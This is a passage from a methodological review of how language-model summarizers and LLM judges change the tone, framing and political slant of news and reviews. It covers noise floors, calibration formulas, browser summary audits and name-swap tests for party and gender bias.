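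Newer evidence is more encouraging, at least for whole articles. In *The Media Bias Detector*, GPT-4o writes a short analysis of each article and then rates its tone from −5 to +5. Three doctoral students in communication rated 50 articles on the same scale, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other. For tone, the students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.77 on average, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.79. For political lean, the figures were 0.76 and 0.80.

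The test is easier than comparing a source with its rewrite, though. Haider and colleagues picked the 50 articles to cover the whole range from very negative to very positive, and raters agree more easily about articles that differ a lot. A source and its paraphrase usually differ a little. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that rated every article two points lower than the students did would correlate with them just as strongly. This offset cancels out if it is the same for sources and outputs, but it creates a false shift if it is larger for human prose than for model prose.

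Agreement was also lower for single sentences. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.49 with each other and 0.51 with GPT-4o on whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral. Haider and colleagues do not rate the political lean of single sentences because such ratings did not appear reliable. Paraphrase studies often work with single sentences, so they use model judges on the kind of text that both models and people rate least reliably.

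A good score from a judge also does not show how readers will react. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models overestimated how well their own debiasing attempts worked.

Some researchers use a jury of several judges and take the majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real juries fall in between. On the clear headlines in *Decoding News Narratives*, the three models were right 70%, 75% and 78% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80% of the time. Independent errors would have given about 84%. On the contestable headlines, the majority matched the original label only 22% of the time, so voting did not settle what counts as framing. The jury in Pastorino and Moosavi's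 study of news summaries consisted of GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all from OpenAI, and models from one company probably share more mistakes than models from three different companies.

### Change rates and the noise floor

Once an instrument has labelled both texts in every pair, the simplest measure is the change rate, the share of pairs whose labels differ. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that model outputs changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases. To interpret a figure like this, a reader needs to know how often the labels would differ even if the models had changed nothing.

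Suppose a classifier labels texts as negative, neutral or positive. It is right 90% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Suppose also that every output has the same evaluation as its source, and that the classifier's errors on the two texts are independent. Both labels are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, and half of those pairs get the same wrong label. The labels therefore match in 81.5% of pairs. The noise floor is the remaining 18.5%, the share of pairs that appear to change although none did.

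The floor rises quickly as accuracy falls. At 85% accuracy it is about 26.6%, so a classifier's errors alone could produce the published 26.42%. At 90% accuracy, the same figure would imply that the sentiment really changed in about 11% of cases. *Can AI Debias the News?* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time about which paragraphs were biased. With two labels and independent errors at that rate, about 14% of unchanged pairs would appear to change.

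A classifier's errors on a source and on the model's output are often correlated, which lowers the noise floor. If a source contains the phrase "killer app" and the classifier wrongly labels it negative, a paraphrase that keeps the phrase will probably get the same wrong label, and the pair will correctly show no change. If a model copies its source word for word, a deterministic classifier has a noise floor of zero. A one-sentence summary shares much less text with a long article, so its floor should be closer to the figure for independent errors. The change rates of a light paraphraser and a summarizer are therefore not directly comparable, even if the same classifier produced both.

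The best way to measure the floor is to run the instrument on pairs that human coders have judged free of any shift. Labelling the same text twice is not enough, because a judge can repeat its mistakes. GPT-4o gave identical tone ratings in all five runs for 37 of the 50 articles that Haider and colleagues used to test its stability, but those ratings could still be wrong.

### Transition tables and regression to the mean

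A change rate also doesn't show the direction of change, so a transition table counts the pairs with each combination of source and output label. The table below shows the expected result when the 90% classifier labels 4,000 pairs in which nothing changed. The true source labels are 1,200 negative, 2,400 neutral and 400 positive.

| Source label | Output negative | Output neutral | Output positive | Total |
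|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 979 | 163 | 78 | 1,220 |
| Neutral | 163 | 1,948 | 129 | 2,240 |
| Positive | 78 | 129 | 333 | 540 |

In total, 740 pairs, or 18.5%, appear to change. But the apparent changes balance, since 163 pairs move from negative to neutral and 163 move back. If a real audit found 300 pairs moving from negative to neutral and only 100 moving the other way, random error would be a poor explanation. (It could still be a good one if the classifier made different errors on sources and outputs, for instance by labelling short texts neutral too often.)

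The same numbers can look like attenuation if the researcher selects sources by the classifier's label. Suppose the model softens nothing, and she studies how it handles criticism by keeping only the 1,220 sources that the classifier labelled negative. The classifier labels 241 of their outputs neutral or positive, so the model seems to have softened one critical text in five. Most of these 241 outputs come from about 140 sources that were never negative, and the classifier has labelled them correctly. The other 108 or so come from sources that really were negative, and the classifier has mislabelled them.

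The part that comes from the mislabelled sources is regression to the mean. Texts chosen for an extreme score tend to score less extremely the second time, because some of them got the first score by chance. When the researcher drops the neutral sources, she also loses the 163 pairs that seem to move from neutral to negative, which she could have used to detect the problem. She can avoid most of it by using people or a different instrument to select the critical sources, and by keeping the neutral ones for comparison.

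### Calibration against expert labels

Researchers can correct a rate for an instrument's errors if experts label a sample of the same texts. Let *a* be the share of the instrument's "not framed" labels that experts call framed, and *b* the share of its "framed" labels that experts call framed. The raw rate is the share of texts that the instrument labels "framed". Then:

calibrated rate = a + (b − a) × raw rate

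The formula counts each "framed" label as *b* of a framed text and each "not framed" label as *a* of one. Pastorino and Moosavi estimated *a* as 0.163 and *b* as 0.778 from 320 summaries that an expert had labelled. With these values, the calibrated rate is 0.163 + 0.615 × the raw rate. Raw rates of 50% and 70% become about 47% and 59%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to about 12 points. No system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%. The correction cannot change the order of the systems, because a higher raw rate always gives a higher calibrated rate. The small differences in ranking that Pastorino and Moosavi mention between their calibrated and uncalibrated results must therefore have some other cause.

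Calibration assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every system and for both human and model text. All 320 expert-labelled summaries came from models, but Pastorino and Moosavi also compare calibrated rates for models with rates for human-written summaries. If the jury misses more framing in human prose than in model prose, the human rate will be too low and the models will look worse by comparison. An expert could check this by labelling a few hundred of the human summaries.

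The assumption can fail even if the jury is equally accurate on every system. Suppose it always catches 80% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half the summaries in the expert sample are framed, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8. For a system that frames 20% of its summaries, the jury flags 32% and the formula gives 39%. For a system that frames 80%, the jury flags 68% and the formula gives 61%. The true gap between the two systems is 60 points, but the jury's uncorrected rates show a gap of 36 and the formula reduces it further, to 22.

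The reason is that *a* and *b* depend on how common framing is, as well as on the jury's skill. When most summaries are unframed, a larger share of the "framed" labels are false alarms. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are what stay constant, a better correction is:

(raw rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives the right answers in the example, 20% and 80%. The first formula works well for estimating the average of the whole pool the experts sampled from, but it can badly understate differences between systems.

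The sample also has to be large enough. If the jury had labeled about half of the 320 summaries as framed, chance alone would leave *a* and *b* each uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

### Testing the judges

Calibration relies on experts, who also disagree. Another way to test an instrument is to make a known change to a text and check whether the instrument detects it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) applies this approach to framing. It changes how a news text presents its facts without changing the facts, then asks models to undo the change. Because the original text and the change are both known, the correct answer doesn't depend on a coder's opinion.

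In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested judges that see the source and the output together and decide whether the meaning is the same. In each of 80 passages, one edit altered how certain, frequent or precise a claim was, for example by turning "some streams" into "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". The judges saw each edit in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the edited sentence, which it copied exactly. The third used the same rewrites but gave the judges a checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency and scope.

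A judge should reject the edited passage every time. The table shows how often each one approved it:

| Judge | Edit alone | Edit inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised false approvals by 23.3 (GLM) to 60.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points, and no passage moved the other way. The checklist then cut false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Some verdicts were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met all the standards Kaliutau had set in advance, but every effect keeps its direction whatever the missing verdicts would have been.

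The judges sometimes noticed the edit. In one passage, "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" was changed to "we always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit on its own but approved the same sentence inside the rewrite, where its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It apparently applied a looser standard of sameness because so much else had been reworded.

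The rise in false approvals is good evidence of a real weakness. A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 contained another change in meaning, which should have given the judges more reason to reject them. In a few cases, though, the new wording around the edit may have softened it. For example, one rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception.

The evidence for the checklist is weaker. Each judge also saw two controls, a passage changed only by an added heading and a passage that denied the source. The judges accepted nearly all of the passages with added headings and rejected every denial. But the experiment included no full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so a judge using the checklist could have scored perfectly by rejecting every rewrite. Most of the rewrites reviewed also had changes besides the planted edit, so it is unclear how often the judges were rejecting the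 edit itself. Anyone who adopts the checklist should first test it on faithful paraphrases.

Kaliutau did not test evaluative words, and the four judges are small, cheap models, much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026. But a judge that misses a change from "often" to "always" seems unlikely to catch a subtler one, from "cruelly" to "harsh". The result also suggests a bias in audits. If judges miss more shifts when more of the text is new, they will overrate the faithfulness of a model that rewrites heavily more than that of one that edits lightly.

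Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested judges that see one text at a time. They first coded 63,926 headlines from three Chinese news outlets for how strongly each was framed. The most common device was a shocking number, which appeared in 20.7% of headlines. For the experiment on models, they wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: an objective one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant and one in the passive voice. They added 29 pairs of real headlines, each with an objective and a manipulative version. Four Chinese models rated every headline five times, on five-point scales, for how misleading it was and how severe the event was.

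The negative verb raised ratings of misleadingness by between 0.33 points (LongCat) and 1.06 points (DeepSeek). A judge of headlines should notice loaded verbs, and the ratings of 20 human raters also rose, by 0.76 points. But the models' reactions to the same edits differed threefold, so a half-point shift from one judge can't be compared with a half-point shift from another.

The severity ratings are more worrying because the judges were supposed to rate the event, not the headline. Emotional headlines made the same events seem 0.65 to 0.88 points more severe, and positive ones made them seem 0.34 to 0.52 points less severe. However, a judge that sees only a headline has little else to go on, and the emotional headlines also changed how the number was given. When the models could read the article too, the bias fell by 54% to 80%, which would leave a shift of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points for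 the emotional headlines. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals for these differences, so their sizes are uncertain, though all four models moved in the same direction.

When an auditor asks a judge whether a summary has kept the facts, the answer may therefore depend partly on the summary's tone. Giving the judge the source article should help, as should asking about facts and wording separately.

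A smaller result is that all four models rated the passive headlines as less misleading than the objective ones. Judges with that preference could score a paraphrase as more neutral only because its grammar makes the person responsible harder to see.

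## Audits of summaries: is evaluation added or removed?

Researchers have run these instruments on tens of thousands of model-written summaries, and their main results conflict. Pastorino and Moosavi found that large language models often frame the news more than human writers do. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia and colleagues found that the summarizers built into web browsers mostly tone the news down. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) counted changes of sentiment in either direction in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, which they later extended as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*.

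| Audit | Texts summarized | Summarizers | Compared with | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | BBC news stories | 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | human-written sentences | framed or not |
| Xia and colleagues | political news from 15 American outlets | three browsers in early 2026 | the source article | slant, party stance, negativity, anger, fear |
| Alessa and colleagues | Amazon reviews and broadcast interviews | six models, most of them small | the source text | positive, neutral or negative |

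### One-sentence summaries of BBC stories

Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark contains 15,499 model-written, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Their jury of three models labelled a summary "framed" if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretive lens. The label covers loaded wording, but also assigning blame and selective emphasis or omission.

The rate for human-written sentences ranged from 31% for health and science to about 53% for politics. Nearly all of the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many also did in health and science. Smaller and older models, such as BART, often fell below it. Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to poor output quality, since a garbled sentence hardly has a frame to detect.

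Within a family of related models, the larger ones framed slightly less than the smaller ones (a correlation of −0.44), but training mattered more than size. Models given extra training on this collection of BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. That is what one would expect if the training made their writing more like the BBC's. The human "summary" in this collection is the article's own opening sentence, and a model that hasn't been trained on the collection has no examples showing that its summary should read like the opening of a BBC story. Some of the extra framing in GPT-4's sentences may therefore be a difference in house style.

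A more basic limit is that nobody labelled the source articles, so when a summary is framed, we can't tell whether the model introduced the frame or copied it from the article. The audit can show that models frame more than the people who wrote the opening sentences, but not that models add framing the articles lack.

The comparison with people is also less reliable than the one between models, because the weights that calibrate the jury's labels come only from model-written summaries. The published rates imply that, before calibration, the jury flagged about 60% of the human-written sentences on politics and 24% of those on health and science, so calibration moved each rate by about seven points.

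Each bar also rests on a small number of summaries. If the 15,499 summaries were spread evenly over the 27 systems and six topics, each combination would have about 96, and chance alone would move a calibrated rate by about six points in either direction. One model's score on one topic is therefore weak evidence, though the tendency of large models to exceed the human rate in politics is harder to dismiss.

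### Summaries in three browsers

Xia and colleagues tested the assistants built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, a program opened 13,777 political news articles in each browser and asked the assistant for its default summary, which produced 41,331 summaries. Five of the 15 outlets lean left, five are centrist and five lean right. The browsers consistently refused to summarize Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so the sample lacks two of the more slanted sources the researchers had considered.

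The language model GPT-5.2 labelled each article and each summary separately for ideological slant, stance toward each party, anger and fear. A smaller classifier labelled negativity. The table gives averages over the three browsers.

| Quality | Articles that have it | Toned down in the summary | Articles without it | Introduced in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 5,396 | 30.8% | 8,381 | 5.3% |
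| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% | 7,018 | 8.8% |
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 5,579 | 2.3% |
| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 3,084 | 11.7% |

Xia and colleagues give the rate of introduced slant as 2.6%, but they also report that 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3% that did not. The 2.6% seems to be the average of two rates, one for neutral articles whose summaries lean left and one for those whose summaries lean right. These rates should be added, because both describe the same group of articles. Averaging is reasonable for reductions in slant, where left-leaning and right-leaning articles are separate groups. The 1.6% they report for introduced party stances has the same problem, and the comparable figure is about 3% for each party. These corrections don't change the conclusion that the browsers remove slant much more often than they add it.

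The 56.1% figure for anger also includes strongly angry articles whose summaries were moderately angry. Based on the published counts, about 49% of the angry articles received summaries with no anger.

In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2's labels agreed reasonably well with a human annotator's, matching 80% of the time for slant and anger and 74% for fear. Random error can't explain why anger disappears much more often than it appears, because if random false alarms were common, many calm articles would seem to receive angry summaries, and only 2.3% did.

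Length might explain why summaries seem less angry than the articles they summarize. If a text is marked 0 only when it contains "no anger at all", a long text is more likely to score above 0, because one angry quotation may be enough. Suppose that every article has 40 sentences and that each sentence has a 2% chance of expressing anger. Then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, of the articles contain some anger. If each article is replaced with ten of its sentences picked at random, only 18% of these extracts contain any. Since a calm article can't produce an angry extract, two-thirds of the angry articles appear to have been calmed, even though the wording of the selected sentences hasn't changed.

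Ten sentences is a realistic summary length, since the 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues checked by hand contained 880 sentences. In practice, anger clusters in some articles, which weakens the effect, and browsers don't pick sentences at random. The data still show a sign of the effect, because longer articles were significantly more likely to lose anger, fear and party stance. Length made no clear difference for negativity or ideological slant. The audit has no human-written summaries of the same length, which would show how much of the reduction comes from shortening alone.

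The measure of slant has a different weakness. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that the writer "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". If an opinion column states that blaming Donald Trump for something is misleading, and a summary reports that the column argues this, the reader gets the same opinion from both. But because the summary attributes the opinion to the column, a judge following the instruction could label the column right-leaning and the summary neutral. An appraisal coder would record a change in engagement but no loss of attitude. Arguably, a good summary of an opinion column should keep the opinion and attribute it to the column.

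Some of the patterns by outlet look like labelling error. Articles labelled right-leaning received more neutral summaries 62% of the time if they came from left-leaning outlets, but 42% of the time if they came from centrist ones. Right-leaning articles are rare in left-leaning outlets, so a larger share of the "right-leaning" labels there will be mistakes, and an article wrongly labelled right-leaning will naturally get a neutral summary. If some slanted articles were also mislabelled as neutral, their summaries would tend to lean the same way as the outlet. In right-leaning outlets, 9% of articles labelled neutral received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones.

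### Republicans, Democrats and Edge

The browsers did not treat the two parties alike. The table shows how often each one toned down an article's stance.

| Article's stance | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Criticizes Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favors Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Criticizes Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% |

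All three browsers softened language in ways that worked against Republicans. They softened criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans, and they softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. They softened praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their 60 summaries and offer an explanation that doesn't require the browsers to be biased. Summaries easily lose praise, because it often consists of a favorable angle or a one-sided choice of quotations, but they keep criticism, which tends to be the substance of the article. In articles against Republicans, the criticism is usually the only subject, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans. The labels partly support this, since 27% of the articles that criticize Democrats also favor Republicans, but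 only 14% of those that criticize Republicans also favor Democrats.

That overlap is too small to explain the whole gap. On average, the browsers toned down 33.3% of articles criticizing Democrats and 22.6% of those criticizing Republicans. If they treated the parties identically, and criticism were easier to lose only when the article also praised the other side, they would have to soften the criticism in about 93% of the overlapping articles and only 11% of the rest to produce both averages. A difference that large is hard to believe. Criticism can be a side theme in other articles too, so the explanation may still be right, but 20 articles are not enough to establish it.

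The evidence about Edge is better, because all three browsers summarized the same articles. Differences between the articles can explain why pro-Republican and anti-Republican stances fare differently, but not why Edge toned down 53% of the pro-Republican articles and Comet 31%. Edge also removed anger most often (from 73% of angry articles, against 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet), so it may soften everything more or write shorter summaries. But then it should also have softened praise of Democrats more than Chrome did, and it didn't. The same pattern appears in ideological slant, where Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers showed no significant difference.

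Xia and colleagues noticed a possible clue in how Edge introduces its summaries. It usually announces a clear, concise summary, but in 3.5% of cases it replaces "concise" with "neutral", including 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Even if every "neutral" opening came with a softened summary, these openings could explain no more than half of Edge's 13-point lead over Chrome on pro-Republican articles. But they suggest that something in the product treats pro-Republican articles as more in need of neutralizing. The audit can't show whether the cause is the model, a hidden instruction or a safety rule.

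The gap between right- and left-leaning articles also varied by topic. On immigration, the browsers moved 36% of right-leaning articles toward neutral but only 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they moved 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones.

### Why fear sometimes rises, and a base-rate example

The browsers toned down fear less often than slant, negativity or anger, and they introduced it more often. To see how summaries add fear, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that had no fear according to GPT-5.2 but gained some in all three summaries. Usually the summary stated a threat or a criticism more directly than the article had. One MSNBC article took 20 paragraphs, with context, arithmetic and quotations from both sides, to explain why a promised government payment was unlikely. The summaries opened by saying that the payments were almost certainly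 not going to happen. Another article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it started, while the summaries told the events in order and so began with the outbreak. The pattern was much the same in another 159 articles that gained negativity in all three summaries, which kept the criticism but dropped most of the mitigating context.

So a summary can strengthen an article's evaluation without adding a claim. The fire summaries only reordered the facts, a change that most of the coding schemes described earlier would not detect.

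The rates for fear, 21.2% toned down and 11.7% introduced, suggest that reductions are a little less than twice as common as introductions. They are actually about six times as common, because far more articles had fear to lose:

- Toned down: 21.2% of 10,693 articles, or about 2,267.
- Introduced: 11.7% of 3,084 articles, or about 361.

This ratio depends on the sample, in which 78% of the articles expressed fear. Suppose that the browsers summarized another 13,777 articles, with the same two rates, but that only 20% of these expressed fear. They would tone down fear in about 584 articles and introduce it in about 1,290. The same summarizers would now look as if they spread alarm. The balance tips when the share of fearful articles falls below 11.7 / (11.7 + 21.2), or about 36%. (It tips at about 47% if only a complete loss of fear counts as a reduction.)

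Comparing these rates can also make a net decrease look like a net increase. On immigration, the browsers introduced fear in 22% of the articles without it and reduced it in 17% of the articles with it. Reductions outnumber introductions if more than 56% of the immigration articles expressed fear, which is very probably the case.

The two rates may change with the mix of articles, since a sports report that expresses no fear differs from a war report that expresses no fear. Still, if an audit reports only an overall change, its result depends partly on which articles the researchers chose.

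### Sentiment in reviews and interviews

Alessa and colleagues had models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews, then used GPT-4o mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. In the published version of the paper, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six models. The earlier version reported 21.86% for four models. The entire increase comes from adding two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the label of 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews, compared with 21.9% to 26.2% for the four older models. The average therefore depends on which models are included, and these figures give no reason to assume that newer models preserve sentiment better.

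GPT-4o mini was 92% accurate, but on an easier task. Alessa and colleagues asked it to guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews from their text, then grouped the ratings into positive, neutral and negative. That test included no interviews or summaries, whereas the audit asked GPT-4o mini a different question, to classify the "framing" of a text. If its accuracy were 92% on every text and its errors were independent, classifier error alone would make about 15% of labels appear to change. Three of the six models changed the labels of 14.5% to 16.0% of reviews, so their results on reviews could be mostly classifier error.

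The direction of the changes is more informative. This table gives changes as a share of all summaries, calculated from the transitions that Alessa and colleagues report for the first four models. It leaves out direct switches between positive and negative, which never exceeded 4%.

| Model | Reviews, toward neutral | Reviews, away from neutral | Interviews, toward neutral | Interviews, away from neutral |
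|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.3% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 9.9% |

Random labelling errors should move about as many texts toward neutral as away from it. In the interviews, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B moved about as many texts in each direction, so they show no clear systematic shift, although each changed more than a fifth of the labels. In the reviews, all four models moved texts toward neutral at least three times as often as away from it. This is good evidence of attenuation, unless GPT-4o mini tends to label summaries neutral because they are summaries.

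According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the study's purchase experiment used examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive. But for these four models, all shifts to positive combined made up about 4% of review summaries.

"Neutral" is an awkward label for reviews, however, because it covers both flat descriptions and texts that mix praise with complaint. In one example, the reviewer calls a tablet fun and useful, loves its apps, and then returns it because the storage is too small. GPT-4o mini labelled this review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary drops most of the praise, but many readers would call the original review negative too, since it ends with a return. On that reading, the summary kept the reviewer's verdict, and the apparent change arose because GPT-4o mini mislabelled the review.

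A peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* objected that without human summaries for comparison, nobody can say whether 21% is a lot. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers are not an option, so the useful question is whether the models' own error rate is acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to release a product, but it doesn't help anyone trying to distinguish the effects of using a model from the effects of shortening a text.

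### Can a prompt preserve evaluation?

Alessa and colleagues also tried telling models to preserve the original sentiment and avoid framing bias. On interviews, the instruction lowered the change rate by about one percentage point for each of the three models that received it. On reviews, it lowered Phi-3's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9% to 24.0%. A general instruction to be faithful therefore seems unreliable as a remedy.

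Liscio and colleagues argue that summaries should keep a journalist's moral language. Their method identifies the morally charged words in an article and has the model retain them. Automated tests, crowdworkers and experts all indicated that this preserved moral framing better without making the summaries worse overall. One limitation is that a summarizer working from a poor list of moral words will keep some words that nobody considers moral and miss others that people do.

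Counts of the moral words that survive in a summary need to be corrected for length. Suppose an 800-word article contains 40 moral words and its 100-word summary contains five. Moral words make up 5% of both texts, even though only one in eight survived. If a prompt to preserve moral words raised the summary's count to ten, they would make up 10% of the summary, twice their share of the article. A summary meant to keep evaluation in proportion to its source can fail by using too many moral words or too few.

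### Why the audits disagree

The claims that models add framing and that they remove it can both be true, because the baselines differ. Suppose coders would call 70 of 100 articles framed, along with 60 of the models' summaries and 50 of the human-written sentences. The models would then appear to remove framing when compared with the articles and to add it when compared with the human sentences. These numbers are invented, since no one has labelled the BBC articles for framing. But human-written summaries do depart from their articles. Liu and colleagues' classifier gave an article and its human-written summary different political labels more than half the time, though some of those differences may have been classifier error.

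The definitions differ as well. Pastorino and Moosavi count "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal" as framed. Xia and colleagues' three measures of political bias would miss it, because it takes no side between Democrats and Republicans and has no obvious ideological slant. A browser that made every story sound like a scandal could therefore still score as politically neutral. Their measures of negativity, anger and fear might detect this kind of framing, as might their separate measure of clickbait and sensationalism.

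Summary length may also affect framing. A summarizer that has ten sentences can report a study, its critics and the government's reply, while one that has a single sentence must choose an angle, which is close to what Pastorino and Moosavi mean by framing. Their own data show a weak link in the opposite direction, with longer outputs framed slightly more often (a correlation of 0.19), but they compare only one-sentence summaries, so they can't show what would happen with ten sentences. They give the average lengths as 147 words for framed summaries and 83 for the rest, which can't be right for single sentences and may be counts of characters.

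The source texts probably matter a great deal. Xia and colleagues chose political articles, a third from right-leaning outlets and a third from left-leaning ones, so there was plenty of slant and anger to remove. The BBC stories include sport, business and science, and a flat report can only stay flat or become more evaluative. The best evidence that the source text matters comes from Alessa and colleagues, who compared types of text while keeping the model and classifier the same. Their models mostly moved opinionated product reviews toward neutral, while the changes in interviews came much closer to balancing out.

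The difference in model generation is the hardest to assess because no audit has given the same articles to both older and newer models. The browsers of 2026 run on far newer models than any in Pastorino and Moosavi's collection, and developers may have trained or instructed these models to sound neutral. That could explain the whole conflict, but the differences in baseline and source texts already seem sufficient to explain it, so there is no need to assume that models have changed direction.

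A single study could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect one-sentence and ten-sentence summaries of the same BBC stories from older models, current browsers and human editors, then code both the summaries and the original articles. If the browsers' one-sentence summaries were more framed than the articles but their ten-sentence summaries were not, length would be the main cause. If the human editors' summaries showed the same pattern, the added framing would be a property of short summaries and not of language models.

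## Tests for shifts that favor one party or group

A summarizer can soften criticism of one party more often than criticism of another even if it treats both parties the same way. The explanation proposed for the browsers is that criticism of Democrats is more often a side theme. Suppose, for example, that a summarizer drops criticism from 20% of the articles where it is the main subject and 60% of those where it is a side remark, whichever party is the target. Suppose also that criticism is the main subject in 90% of the articles that criticize Republicans but only 60% of those that criticize Democrats. The summarizer will then drop 24% of the criticism of Republicans (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%) and 36% of the criticism of Democrats (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%), a 12-point gap caused entirely by the difference between the articles.

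In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) showed how badly uneven sources can distort a bias score. In their collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, roughly a third of the gendered words refer to women. Stories with more male words are more often about sport, and those with more female words are more often about family. Steen and Markert wrote simple programs that select sentences from these stories. One picks three sentences at random. "Topic" ignores gender but takes six sentences from a sports story and one from a family story. "Sexist" picks the sentences with the most male words from sports stories and the most female words from family stories.

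The obvious score is the distance between women's share of the gendered words and one half. On that score, the Random program looks biased (0.15) and the Sexist program looks almost fair (0.02). If the distance is measured from women's share in the source stories instead, the Random program no longer looks biased (0.02), but the Topic program still scores worse (0.14) than the Sexist program (0.10).

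### The swap design

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the same text twice, with only the party, gender or group changed:

1. Choose source texts that would still make sense if they were about the other party or group.
2. Make a twin of each text by changing names, pronouns and titles, and check that nothing else has changed.
3. Score the source texts with the measuring instrument, and replace it if twins get different scores.
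4. Have the model summarize both versions separately, several times each, because its output varies from run to run.
5. Hide the swapped names in the summaries before anyone codes the evaluative wording.
6. Compare each summary with its twin, and test whether the differences run in one direction over many pairs.

A summarizer that treats the groups alike should keep the same amount of criticism, on average, from both versions of a source, since any unfairness in the source is equal in both. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide how much criticism a neutral summary would contain.

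Here is an invented pair:

- Source: "Democrats [or Republicans] rammed the budget through at midnight and brushed aside warnings about its cost."
- Summary of the first version: "Democrats passed the budget at midnight despite warnings about its cost."
- Summary of the second version: "Republicans rammed the budget through at midnight despite warnings about its cost."

The source has two disapproving expressions, "rammed" and "brushed aside". The first summary keeps neither and the second keeps one. That difference could be luck, so suppose a researcher tests 200 pairs. The model keeps the criticism in both summaries in 110 pairs, in neither in 50, only in the Republican version in 28, and only in the Democratic version in 12. It keeps criticism of Republicans 69% of the time and criticism of Democrats 61% of the time. If the names made no difference, the 40 mismatched pairs should split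 about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

Swapping party names can make a text false or strange. "Republican senators defended abortion rights" is more surprising than the same sentence about Democrats, so a good summarizer might give it more prominence. The test also detects only differences caused by the name. A model that weakened every argument for lower taxes, whoever made it, would pass, even though this would mostly affect one party.

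### Care records with the gender changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the design at the London School of Economics. The sources were 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers wrote for one London local authority. Rickman used the language model Llama 3 to create a version of each with the gender changed, and discarded pairs that differed in number of sentences or words per sentence. Rickman also excluded records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

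Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were small open models from 2024. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks.

The results depended on the model. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, while Gemma showed the most. These are some of the words that Gemma used at different rates:

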